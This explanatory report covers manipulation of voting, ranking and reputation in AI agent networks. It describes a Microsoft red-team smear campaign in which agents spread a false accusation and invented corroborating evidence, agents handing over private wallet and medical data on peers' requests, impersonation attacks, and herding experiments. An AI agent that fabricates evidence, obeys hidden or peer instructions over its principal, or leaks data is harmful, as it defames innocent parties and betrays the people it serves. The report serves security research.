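# Manipulation of reputation and voting signals in networks of autonomous AI agents

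## How agents vote on, rank and rate one another

An AI agent is a language model that runs with tools, memory and a goal, and acts without a person approving each step. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. An agent network is a shared platform where agents with different principals post, message, vote or trade. One example is Moltbook, a social network that opened to AI agents in January 2026. Microsoft runs another internally, and some public registries record agents' ratings of one another on a blockchain.

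These platforms use signals familiar from human forums. Agents vote posts up or down, the platform sorts posts by their votes, and accounts gain or lose standing as others vote on their work. An agent cannot read everything or investigate every stranger, so it relies on the judgments of earlier agents. Anyone who can produce votes, ratings or reports that don't reflect real judgments can therefore influence what later agents read and whom they trust.

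### How an agent reads a platform and acts on it

An agent needs something to start it, usually a timer called a heartbeat that wakes it at intervals to read the platform and act. On the internal platform in Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026), the timer fires every few minutes. *Heartbeat*, a documentation page for the open-source agent framework OpenClaw, gives a default interval of thirty minutes, or an hour under some login settings. At each heartbeat, OpenClaw sends the model a standard prompt to read a checklist file and follow it strictly. If nothing on the list needs attention, the model returns a short acknowledgement, which OpenClaw discards.

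A platform can enter this loop through the checklist. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Moltbook does it. The file that installs the platform on an agent includes instructions for the agent to fetch a second checklist from Moltbook's own server every thirty minutes and carry out its steps. The agent looks at the feed, may comment or post, and is then inactive until the next fetch. The platform's operator thus writes part of the agent's instructions, alongside the principal.

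The feed is the ranked list of posts that the platform shows each reader. A language model can use only the text in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once, so the software has to paste the feed into a message. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (Roytburg and Ippolito, 2026) describes such a message for a simulated network. It opens with a recap of the agent's recent posts and comments, the replies they received and the accounts the agent interacts with most. A one-line reminder of the agent's persona follows. The feed comes next, with a few posts from frequent contacts at the top and the twenty highest-ranked posts below. Each entry shows a number, the author, the opening line and a mark if the post has a discussion. The agent must make a separate tool call to read the discussion, and it has six calls before its turn ends.

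A post ranked twenty-first therefore doesn't appear in that agent's general feed, though a person could scroll down to it. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) uses a tighter limit of ten ranked posts in its simulated network.

Agents on a network can commonly post, comment, upvote, downvote, send direct messages and report accounts for breaking rules, but the available actions vary by platform. The *Belief Cascades* simulator has no downvote but lets agents like, repost, quote, follow, unfollow or do nothing. Agents on Microsoft's platform can also send money and trade goods. Roytburg and Ippolito's agents have no vote button. Their simulator adds a like to a post when the post draws new comments, so an angry rebuttal adds likes to a post just as praise does.

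### The path of one vote

Suppose an agent wakes, finds a post by another agent in its feed and upvotes it. The platform adds one to the post's net votes (upvotes minus downvotes), computes a score from the new total and the time of posting, and sorts the feed by score. Engagement-based ranking like this orders posts by the votes or comments they have drawn, so that readers see popular posts first. If the vote moves the post from twenty-third place to eighteenth and the feed holds twenty posts, agents that wake a minute later receive a post they would otherwise have missed. Some of them upvote it too, which raises its total before the next sort.

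A vote on a post also affects its author's reputation score, which platforms compute from other accounts' votes, ratings or reports. Moltbook calls this score karma. On Microsoft's platform, a low score restricts an agent's access to certain tools, so votes on past posts affect what the author can do next. The platform also makes agents wait thirty minutes between posts, whatever their score. Other agents can use the score to decide whom to believe or trade with. A downvote makes the post less prominent in the feed and lowers the author's score, bringing the author closer to losing access to tools.

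### A worked ranking example

How much one vote moves a post depends on the formula. Reddit, the human discussion site whose design Moltbook borrowed, published its "hot" formula, and Miller (2015), in *Deriving the Reddit Formula*, sets it out in full. For a post with more upvotes than downvotes it comes to

score = log₁₀(net votes) + t / 45,000

where t is the time of posting, in seconds after a fixed date in December 2005. The base-10 logarithm rises by 1 each time its input grows tenfold. Going from 1 net vote to 10 therefore adds 1 to the score, and so does posting 45,000 seconds later, which is 12.5 hours. A post from eight in the morning with 10 net votes ties with a post from half past eight that evening with 1. mitodl's *Sorting*, the documentation of a forum that runs on Reddit's code, gives the same interval.

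For negative totals the formula takes the logarithm of the total's size and subtracts it. In terms of freshness, votes are worth the following:

| Net votes | Head start over a post with 1 net vote |
|---|---|
| −10 | −12.5 hours |
| 1 | none |
| 2 | 3.8 hours |
| 5 | 8.7 hours |
| 10 | 12.5 hours |
| 50 | 21.2 hours |
| 100 | 25 hours |
| 1,000 | 37.5 hours |

The first few votes affect a post's rank the most. Nine extra votes on a post that has 1 offset 12.5 hours of age, while the same nine on a post that has 1,000 offset about three minutes. An attacker with a handful of accounts therefore gains the most by voting early. A 12.5-hour lead matters little in a feed where most posts collect hundreds of votes, but it matters a great deal in a quiet forum, where an agent that wakes every thirty minutes reads the feed about 25 times before a new post with a single vote can catch up.

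The current time appears nowhere in the formula. As Miller explains, old scores never shrink; newer posts simply start from higher ones. Miller also shows what kind of reader the formula suits. Suppose a visitor reloads the page at random moments, gains one unit of value from a new post they like, loses one from a new post they dislike and gets nothing from a post they have already seen. With U upvotes, D downvotes and an age of t seconds, the expected value of showing a post is roughly

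(U − D) / (U + D + 2) × e^(−λt)

where λ is the rate of reloading and the last factor is the chance that the visitor has not yet seen the post. The logarithm of this expression nearly matches Reddit's formula if the visitor returns every 5.43 hours on average. An agent on a thirty-minute heartbeat returns about eleven times as often.

The match is inexact because Reddit's version doesn't divide by total votes. A post with 10 upvotes and no downvotes therefore gets the same score as one posted at the same moment with 60 upvotes and 50 downvotes, whose 50 extra upvotes cancel its downvotes. Under Miller's expression, the post with no downvotes would score about nine times as high.

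Reddit's formula is one example, and agent platforms may use others. Roytburg and Ippolito keep its form but divide the time in seconds by 800, so a tenfold rise in votes offsets little more than 13 minutes of age. They also add random noise to each agent's ranking so that agents don't all see the same list. Blender, the open-source graphics project, adapted Reddit's code to count negative votes more heavily on controversial entries. Lemmy, an open-source forum platform, divides the logarithm of the votes by a power of the post's age. Under its default settings, a post about 3.6 hours old with 10 net votes ties with a two-hour-old post with 1 net vote, so the nine extra votes offset roughly an hour and a half of age. The formulas differ widely in how much age votes can offset, but in all of them the early votes have the most effect.

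### What a vote count assumes

Counting votes is a sound way to find good posts only if each vote reflects a separate judgment. The jury theorem expresses this idea mathematically. The version in Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* assumes that each voter is right with the same probability, above one half, and independently of the others. The chance that the majority is right then rises towards certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time in a group of 11 and about 98 per cent of the time in a group of 101.

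If one party casts all 101 votes, or 100 voters copy the first, the majority is right 60 per cent of the time, as often as a single voter, although the vote total looks the same. Anyone relying on a vote count therefore assumes that the voters are distinct parties and that each judges independently. In an agent network, this assumption can fail in at least four ways.

The most direct way to corrupt voting among agents is with Sybil accounts, which one party controls but presents as independent. Douceur proved in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about participants' resources and coordination. A language model makes the accounts easier to run because it can write in a different style for each one and reply when questioned. Owning several accounts isn't necessarily deceptive.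 Microsoft's platform, for example, allows a principal to have more than one agent, which becomes deceptive when those agents pass for unrelated parties. Outsiders may have little evidence to check, since Moltbook's public interface shows how many votes a post has but not who cast them, as Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues note in *Let There Be Claws* (2026).

Agents may copy one another's votes even when no attacker is involved. Herding is choosing what others have chosen instead of following one's own judgment, and an agent that sees a high vote total may take it as a reason to add another vote. If enough agents do so, the result is a cascade, a self-reinforcing run of choices in which early choices shape later ones. Roytburg and Ippolito hide comment counts from their agents to reduce herding, but an agent can still infer that an item at the top of the feed has done well.

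A subtler problem is that two agents with different principals, honest intentions and no contact may still run on the same language model. If that model tends to accept a certain kind of false claim, both agents are likely to accept it. Fifty upvotes may then be closer to one opinion sampled fifty times than to fifty opinions. Dietrich and Spiekermann call the independence assumption highly problematic even for voters who never communicate, and a common model gives agents one more reason to err together. The hundred or so agents on Microsoft's platform had varied instructions and memories, but all ran on models from OpenAI's GPT family. Counting principals instead of accounts would deal with Sybil accounts but not with errors that come from a shared model.

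The last failure comes from how agents read posts. A post enters the model's context window as text, alongside the principal's instructions and the platform's checklist, and the model cannot reliably distinguish content it should assess from instructions it should follow. An attacker can hide an instruction in a post, such as to upvote it and repeat its claim, and an agent that complies votes without judging the post. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Microsoft Research treats agents' readiness to follow instructions from peers as a separate vulnerability. The voting accounts are real and belong to different principals, so a check for Sybil accounts would not flag them.

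### Visibility, apparent evidence, dissent and standing

Attacks on these signals aim at different things, and a defence that protects one of them may do nothing for another.

Early votes, or comments where comments affect ranking, move a post into the part of the feed that agents receive, and downvotes push rival posts out of it. Greater visibility gives more agents the chance to read and believe a post, but does not make them believe it.

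Apparent evidence is the support that a claim seems to have. A reader will usually treat an accusation confirmed by ten accounts as better founded than one made by a single account. The confirmations may come from Sybil accounts, or from agents with no link to the attacker that engage in fabricated corroboration, meaning they invent supporting details for a claim they have no evidence for. This manipulation can work without ranking, because an attacker can send false confirmations to a single target by direct message.

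A sceptical comment might stop a false claim, but downvotes can push it so far down that others don't read it. Where votes feed into reputation, downvotes also penalise the comment's author. Later readers who see no objections cannot tell whether nobody disagreed or the disagreement was hidden.

An account's reputation carries over from one thread to the next. An attacker can use votes and ratings to raise the reputation scores of its own accounts so that others trust them, or to lower a competitor's score until the competitor loses customers or access to tools. Where a platform acts on complaints, an attacker can also file a false report against an agent that broke no rule. The report can lead to a penalty even if no other agent reads it.

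## A staged smear campaign on Microsoft's internal agent platform

On 30 April 2026, Microsoft Research published the results of a red-team exercise in which researchers attacked a live internal platform with more than 100 AI agents to find its weaknesses. In one attack, they tried to turn the network against an innocent agent through the forum's ordinary posts, comments and votes, without leaving a trace of who had started the campaign.

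### The platform and its agents

The agents run on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or a GPT-5-class model. They use the forum, send each other direct messages, schedule meetings and trade in a marketplace, so an agent with a bad reputation can lose business as well as votes. Each agent keeps a persistent context, so material from earlier sessions stays available to it. When the red team began, the agents had been talking for weeks and had formed relationships and reputations through their own activity. The accounts the attacker used therefore had established reputations that could make the attacker's claims more credible.

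The operators enforce the 30-minute wait between posts and take tools away from low scorers, and they also cap tool use. These limits restrain a single account that floods the forum, but they do little to stop an accusation that dozens of accounts each repeat a few times.

The agents also readily acted on requests from peers. In a separate test, the attacker sent one agent a message framed as a relay game, with instructions to retrieve its principal's private wallet data, send the data back and forward the message to another agent. All six agents in the test group complied, and the message circulated for more than twelve minutes until they reached their action limits. Agents that share private data with a stranger on request are also unlikely to refuse a request for an upvote.

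### From one post to 299 comments

The attacker, which Microsoft Research calls Alice, began by manipulating an agent called Bob into writing on the public forum that the target, Charlie, was behaving suspiciously. The claim was false, and it was hard to rebut because a charge of suspicious behaviour doesn't specify an act that Charlie could disprove.

Alice then nudged a few other agents to upvote the post and comment on it. Their comments added fabricated corroboration, and the activity made the post more visible. As engagement grew, more agents saw that the accusation already had support, treated it as credible and spread it.

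The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, a large part of the network. Bob wrote 108 of the comments, or 36 per cent, while the other 41 agents wrote an average of 4.7 each. Bob kept the thread going, probably without further prompting from Alice, since an agent that wakes every few minutes and finds new replies to its own post is likely to answer them.

Microsoft Research does not say how long the campaign lasted. If the 30-minute wait applied to comments as well as posts, Bob would have needed more than 53 hours to write 108 comments. If it applied only to new posts, the agents could have filled the thread in well under a day, leaving their principals much less time to notice.

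Some agents added false details, claiming that Charlie had been "probing for access permissions", which turned a vague suspicion into an accusation of a recognisable security offence. One agent objected that the thread was "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes. Microsoft Research describes a self-reinforcing cycle in which visibility brought in more agents, those agents invented evidence, and votes spread the story to new readers.

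### How far one campaign reaches as evidence

A single campaign shows that this can happen among agents with real tools and a shared history, but not how often it would. Microsoft Research reports no control run in which Bob posts the same accusation and Alice doesn't nudge the other agents, so nobody can tell how many of the 299 comments her nudges caused. It also reports no run with hidden votes, so it is unclear whether the upvotes spread the claim or the agents respond to any busy thread regardless of its score.

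The report also doesn't break down the invented details by model. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024 and the first GPT-5 models in 2025, so a breakdown could suggest whether the problem is shrinking or growing with newer models.

It is also unclear which agents fabricated the corroboration. According to the description of the set-up, the agents that Alice nudged added some of it. The results attribute the claim about access permissions only to "other agents", which could mean an uninvolved agent that made the story up or a nudged agent that wrote what Alice had suggested. Only the first would be evidence of invention without prompting. The comment total doesn't separate agents that backed the accusation from those that questioned it. Microsoft Research doesn't report what happened to Charlie's reputation score or whether Charlie lost access to any tools. It lists controlled benchmarks among the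 work that should follow.

### Why agents invent supporting evidence

Controlled studies supply some of the missing comparisons, although none described below includes a forum with upvotes. They suggest that agents make up facts about people even when nobody is trying to deceive them. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each member of a group a separate agent and had the agents agree on a shared food order, a restaurant reservation or a trip. Although there was no attacker, 58 per cent of runs with Claude Opus 5 and 53 per cent with Claude Sonnet 5 contained at least one claim about a person that the speaker's information did not support.

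Those percentages are shares of whole runs, each with 4 to 16 agents exchanging messages, so the rate per message must be much lower. An AI judge identified the unsupported claims, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its labels against human ones. Still, both Claude models are newer than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so the behavior isn't limited to older systems.

The likely explanation is that a language model produces text that fits the text before it. When an agent opens a thread in which several accounts report odd behaviour by Charlie, another report fits well, and one with a new detail fits better than a bare "me too". If the agent's context holds nothing else about Charlie, the detail has to come from the model's general idea of how suspicious agents behave, which typically includes probing for permissions. Microsoft Research did not test this explanation, but in its separate fake-auditor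 test, one agent reported completing a verification that did not appear in the system logs.

An agent can also invent reasons to dismiss the evidence against a claim. In *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), ten agents discussed a factual question for 16 rounds, with up to three of them arguing for a false answer. After every round, the researchers privately asked each ordinary agent for its answer. In one run, the attackers insisted that the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born in Orchies. The correct answer is Amsterdam, but by the end of the second round an ordinary agent privately agreed with the attackers, "despite many sources incorrectly stating Amsterdam".

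Unlike the Microsoft campaign, this experiment had a control. Without an attacker, 0.6 per cent of the ordinary agents finished on the false answer, compared with 44.8 per cent with one attacker and 60.5 per cent with three. Agents that had switched to the false answer also influenced others. With three attackers, an agent had a 9 per cent chance of switching in a given round if no other ordinary agent had switched, and a 66 per cent chance if five or more had. Part of that rise may come from the questions themselves, because an answer that fooled five agents is probably easier to believe than one that fooled none. But the pattern matches the Microsoft campaign, in which agents that Alice had never approached did much of the smearing.

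Huang and colleagues also found that agents often accept a false answer without saying so. With three attackers present, ordinary agents privately held the false answer after 51.6 per cent of their turns but openly endorsed it in only 19.7 per cent. If forum agents behave the same way, counting hostile comments would underestimate how many agents distrust the target.

An agent that endorses the false claim in public is also more likely to adopt it than one that corrects it. Among agents that held the true answer and spoke first in a round, 27.8 per cent of those that endorsed the false claim believed it by the end of the round, compared with 1.8 per cent of those that corrected it. The researchers caution that they have not shown that endorsing causes the switch. If it does, an agent that Alice nudged into writing a supporting comment may have persuaded itself as well as others.

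### Agreement with peers

Agreement among peers can change a model's answer, even without arguments. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, asked four small open-weight models 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered alone, then saw the answers of six simulated peers, given without reasons, and answered again. In the split condition, three peers chose the right answer and the other three each chose a different wrong one. In the remaining conditions, all six agreed on either the right answer or a wrong one.

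| Model | Right answers abandoned, peers split | Right answers abandoned, peers all wrong | Wrong answers corrected, peers split | Wrong answers corrected, peers all right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

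Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct, because unanimous wrong peers increased switches from right to wrong answers by 47 percentage points, while unanimous right peers increased switches from wrong to right by 19. The study's design accounts for some of that gap. The right answer already leads by three votes to one in the split condition, so moving to unanimous right peers is a smaller change than moving to unanimous wrong ones. The questions a model first gets wrong are also likely to be harder, as the researchers point out.

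The 62.9 per cent figure is more relevant to the smear because it covers models that had worked out the right answer and dropped it after reading six short messages. An agent that reads about Charlie usually has no answer of its own to drop. However, Qwen followed a unanimous group almost every time, right or wrong, while Gemma rarely changed its answer. Without a breakdown by model, the Microsoft campaign could reflect a network of agents that behave like Qwen, or a few very suggestible agents among many that rarely change their answers.

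Agreement among peers also makes wrong answers converge. Of the answers that were wrong from the start, 56.8 per cent changed to the wrong answer that all six peers had chosen. On a forum, agents with different vague doubts about Charlie could similarly settle on the same invented offence, and a reader would then take their matching accounts as confirmation.

### When agents cannot check a claim

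An agent that wanted to verify the accusation could only read Charlie's public posts or ask Charlie directly. But if the alleged probing took place in private messages, only someone with access to the platform's logs could rule it out.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) set up this kind of situation deliberately in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*. They wrote 540 false claims about invented things and gave each claim to groups of six agents, one of which promoted it. The agents could message each other and search a small simulated web, where every agent that accepted the claim published an article supporting it. The ten models tested accepted between 0 and 9.1 per cent of the claims when asked about them in isolation. After ten rounds of interaction, the honest agents accepted between 34 and 96 per cent. GPT-5.5 went from 2.6 to about 50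 per cent.

The software made the convinced agents publish, so their articles don't prove that agents invent claims spontaneously. Acceptance stayed high even when honest agents published nothing. The result does show how an agent can research a claim and still be misled. The background pages on the simulated web never mentioned the invented things, so a search could turn up support for a claim but no refutation. Similarly, agents on Microsoft's forum that looked for more about Charlie would have found a long thread of accusations.

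Memory may make a rumour seem even more certain. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) found that the software that condenses an agent's conversations into stored facts can turn a casual, hedged remark into a confident, dated assertion, which the agent later treats as verified. The agents responded to how confident the wording was and ignored where the claim came from. A comment that Charlie seemed a little odd could therefore return a week later as a recorded fact. Microsoft's agents carry material over between sessions, but it is unknown whether their software condenses it in this way.

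Checking with another agent doesn't help if both agents have the same blind spot. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on OpenClaw with their own email and chat accounts and let twenty researchers probe them for two weeks. One researcher emailed two of the agents, posing as their owner, to warn that an impostor had taken over the owner's account on the chat service Discord. Both agents correctly rejected the email, but they verified this by asking the Discord account whether the owner still controlled it, and an impostor would also have said yes. Each agent then took the other's agreement as further confirmation.

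Agents judge gossip better when they can compare it with behaviour. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) describes a game in which language-model agents decide whom to cooperate with, partly from public gossip. Two colluding attackers cheated at every turn, praised each other and spread false criticism of honest players. With most models, the honest agents still came out ahead. The more capable agents compared the public reports with each other, discounted the invented criticism and stopped cooperating with the cheats. Cheating in that game shows up in a player's moves, but the conduct Charlie was accused of on Microsoft's forum never happened, so there was no record of it to check.

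### Borrowed reputation

The accusation against Charlie appeared under Bob's name, though Bob's principal had neither written nor approved it. Alice never posted about Charlie, and according to Microsoft Research, nothing in the activity led back to Alice. A reputation score belongs to an account, but anyone who can steer what the account posts can use that score. If forum users later downvote the accusation, Bob's score falls, and Bob may lose tools as a result. Alice's score doesn't change, and Alice can then recruit another agent.

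In another test in the same exercise, the attacker, Alice, told one agent that it was the "onboarding buddy" of a second agent and should ask about that agent's set-up. The first agent wrote its own friendly questionnaire, which contained no trace of Alice, and over five messages obtained a medical schedule, a preferred pharmacy and an emergency contact. A search for copied text would miss this kind of attack, because the agent didn't forward Alice's message. Agents on the platform also forwarded fabricated security alerts to their human principals, so a false accusation can reach people who never open the forum.

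It is unclear how much Bob's reputation contributed. Qu and colleagues tested a rough equivalent by giving some of their simulated peers titles such as "team leader". When the peers were split, giving one of them a title raised the share of right answers that models abandoned from 15.6 to 20.6 per cent, a small effect next to that of a unanimous group. With five titled peers instead of one, models moved to the titled peers' answer about 30 percentage points more often when it was right and 28 points more often when it was wrong. A title in a prompt differs from a score earned over weeks, but the comparison suggests that the crowd under Bob's post mattered more than his standing.

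The attacker doesn't have to stay involved, either. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave five agents partial views of an object's movements, which they had to combine to work out where it ended up. When every agent was honest, a majority of those other than one key witness voted for the right place in 72.5 per cent of runs. When that witness lied, the figure was 14.2 per cent. In a second test, with GPT-5.5 for all the agents, the witness left before the discussion began. If it left without testifying, the rest reached a correct majority in 93 of 120 runs. If it made one false statement before leaving, they did so in 37, close to the result when the liar stayed throughout. Honest agents kept repeating and defending the statement. On this evidence, Bob's 108 comments may have done more to keep the thread visible than to convince anyone.

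Shapira and colleagues report a second case of defamation by impersonation. After the main two weeks of their study, one researcher posed as the owner of an agent called Ash and announced an emergency, claiming that a man named Haman Harasha was trying to harm the owner and all Jews. Haman is the villain in the Book of Esther. The researcher told Ash to alert all its email contacts and to ask other agents to write about the man on Moltbook. Ash sent the emails, and several recipients asked about them within minutes. It could not post on Moltbook itself because of a temporary suspension unrelated to the test.

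The case supports half of the Microsoft finding. An attacker again spread a false accusation through an agent that others had reason to trust, without the real owner's involvement. But this attacker claimed an owner's authority, which agents are supposed to obey, whereas Alice worked as an outsider. There were no votes, and Shapira and colleagues record no agent that repeated the accusation or added evidence to it. Their agents also refused some similar requests. When a researcher without an owner's authority asked one to publish a fake system notice containing hidden instructions for other agents, it decoded the hidden text and refused.

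The idea for the Haman test came from an accurate warning. A researcher had asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira complied. When they later read each other's activity summaries in a shared channel, Doug told Mira that the researcher was trying the same manipulation on both of them, and they agreed to be more careful. Some agents on Microsoft's platform also began posting security warnings. Doug's message and Bob's post look much alike to a reader who saw none of the events, since both are an agent's account of someone else's misconduct. A platform that removed every unproven accusation would therefore remove true warnings as well as smears.

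## Popularity counts and runaway cascades: the Music Lab experiment repeated with agents

Researchers can't tell from a single smear campaign how much the visible votes mattered. Sociologists had a similar problem with hit songs. A song becomes popular only once, so they couldn't tell whether it won on merit or because the first few buyers happened to like it. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) got around this by running the same small music market several times in parallel, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. In October 2026, researchers at Cornell and Stanford repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of people.

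### The human experiment

The music market was a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands. Most of the participants came from a website popular with American teenagers. They clicked on a song in a menu, rated it while it played and could then download it.

The site assigned each visitor at random to one of nine "worlds". In the independent world, the menu listed only the bands and their songs. In the other eight, it also showed how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song, with all counts starting at zero. The independent world therefore measured each song's appeal without social influence, and the differences between the other eight showed how much the outcome depended on chance.

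Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people in each influence world and 1,400 in the independent one. In the first run, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each visitor. In the second, they appeared in a single column, with the most downloaded song at the top in the influence worlds.

In both experiments, visible counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less so, and a song could do well in one world and poorly in another. Both effects were stronger with the sorted column. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other song could end up almost anywhere. *Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) describes a follow-up with 12,207 participants that falsified the counts by reversing the popularity order. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

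### The same market with agents

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) kept the Music Lab experiment's parallel worlds and ran them separately for 13 language models. Each model had one independent world of 1,440 agents and 16 worlds of 720 agents each, eight with weak influence and eight with strong. The experiment used 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in total.

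A music generator had produced the 48 songs, which were new and so could not have been in any model's training data. The agents received only titles and lyrics. Each agent had a persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. It read all 48 titles, chose exactly four, and read the lyrics of those four, about 150 words each. It then answered yes or no to whether it would recommend each song to others. Every yes added one to that song's count before the next agent began.

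Under weak influence, each agent saw the songs in its own random order, with the counts beside the titles. Under strong influence, the songs were sorted from most to least recommended, and agents were told this in the prompt. In both cases, the counts were visible when the agent chose its four songs and when it judged them. The counts could therefore help a popular song in two ways, by leading more agents to open it and by leading more of those agents to approve of it.

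### Two measures of a cascade

Hashemi and colleagues needed to know whether the agents departed from the choices they would have made alone, and whether chance decided where they ended up. They used a separate measure for each. Both start from a song's market share, its fraction of all the recommendations in its world. Suppose there are only three songs and two influence worlds:

| Song | Share in the independent world | Share in world 1 | Share in world 2 |
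|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80% | 10% |
| B | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| C | 20% | 10% | 80% |

Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a world has moved from independent choice. If p is a song's share in the influence world and q its share in the independent world, then

divergence = sum over all songs of p × ln(p / q)

For world 1 this is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.20. For world 2, where the least appealing song won, it is about 0.84. A world that matched the independent shares exactly would score zero. The formula would divide by zero if a song had no recommendations in the independent world, so Hashemi and colleagues first add half a recommendation to every song's count.

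Unpredictability measures how much the influence worlds differ. It is the difference in a song's share between two worlds, averaged over every pair of worlds and then over all songs. In the example, the differences are 70, 0 and 70 percentage points, so unpredictability is about 0.47. For the two worlds to match, 70 per cent of the recommendations in one of them, half the sum of those differences, would have to go to a different song.

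Divergence can be high even when unpredictability is low. If both worlds had ended with song C on 80 per cent, each would still have a divergence of 0.84, but unpredictability would be zero. Seeing the counts would have changed the agents' choices in the same way each time, and an observer could have forecast the winner. A cascade raises both measures when its outcome depends on early accidents.

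### How far the agents herded

For every model, agents' choices diverged significantly from their independent choices once they could see the counts. On average, divergence was about nine times the human level under weak influence and about four times under strong influence. Sorting the list by count raised average divergence by 65 per cent, with increases for 12 of the 13 models, all except Claude Sonnet 4.6.

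The gap between agents and people is narrower for sorted lists, probably because people rely so heavily on list order. Even when the order was random, Music Lab's visitors clicked far more often on songs near the top, while most of the models chose almost evenly from all 48 positions. The count beside a title was enough to influence the models, so shuffling a list but leaving its counts visible would probably not stop agents from herding.

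Unpredictability also rose. Under strong influence, it averaged 0.0292 for the eight non-reasoning models, which answer without working through intermediate steps first. With 48 songs, about 70 per cent of recommendations would have to switch songs for two worlds to match, the same as in the three-song example. When the same models chose independently, about 7 per cent would have to switch for two random halves of the population to match.

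The first few agents largely determined the outcome. Hashemi and colleagues correlated songs' shares among the first 30 agents in a world with their shares among the remaining 690, and shares in the influence worlds with those in the independent world. A correlation of 1 means one set of shares predicts the other perfectly, and 0 means it doesn't help predict the other. The table lists the models by their score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of agentic tasks, coding, problem-solving and scientific reasoning.

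| Population | Index score | Match with independent choices, weak | Match with first 30, weak | Match with independent choices, strong | Match with first 30, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | – | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
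| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 21 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5 nano | 19 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 14 | 0.37 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7 | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 6 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

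With all 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal did when influence was strong. When influence was weak, this was true of every model except GPT-5. With Gemma 3 4B and a sorted list, the later agents reproduced the early ranking almost exactly, and appeal hardly mattered.

Thirty agents are about 4 per cent of a world, which suggests that an attacker could decide the outcome with a small number of early accounts. Hashemi and colleagues did not test this by planting early leaders. The leaders in their worlds emerged by chance and partly on merit. They cite earlier work on a question-and-answer platform in which language models chose options more often when those options were artificially boosted.

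Some of the contrast between agents and people comes from the amount of data. Music Lab's visitors downloaded little more than one song each, so the first 30 people in a world produced roughly 40 downloads spread over 48 songs. Thirty agents could produce up to 120 recommendations, which give a much more reliable measure of the early ranking. However, small numbers can't explain the gap in divergence, because chance variation increases divergence and the human worlds, with fewer choices in each, had more chance variation.

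Other differences are harder to rule out. People listened to songs and decided whether to download them, while agents read lyrics and decided whether to recommend them. People could also leave at any time, and the median visitor played one song and downloaded none, but every agent had to open four songs. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human figures as a rough benchmark and call for a matched experiment with people. Their comparisons between models don't have this problem, because every model had the same songs and instructions.

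Agents also agreed with each other more than people did when they saw no counts. In the independent worlds, where counts were hidden, the Gini coefficient averaged 0.45 for agents and 0.19 for people. This coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when every song gets an equal share to nearly 1 when one song gets everything. Giving agents on the same model different personas did not make their tastes as varied as a human audience's, so a high count can reflect a shared preference as well as herding.

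The main pattern held after two changes to the set-up. Hashemi and colleagues lowered the non-reasoning models' temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and the average divergence for those models rose slightly, from 1.62 to 1.75. Letting agents open 12 songs instead of four reduced average divergence across all 13 models from 1.19 to 0.75, probably because agents could sample less popular songs after opening the favourites. Forum agents with few tool calls per turn, like Roytburg and Ippolito's, are likely to be closer to the four-song limit.

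### Why human cascades correct themselves

A bad early choice doesn't have to last. According to *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019), a crowd locks in on an inferior option only if the chance that the next person chooses it is at least as large as the share of people who have chosen it so far. If the chance is smaller, new choices tend to pull the share down.

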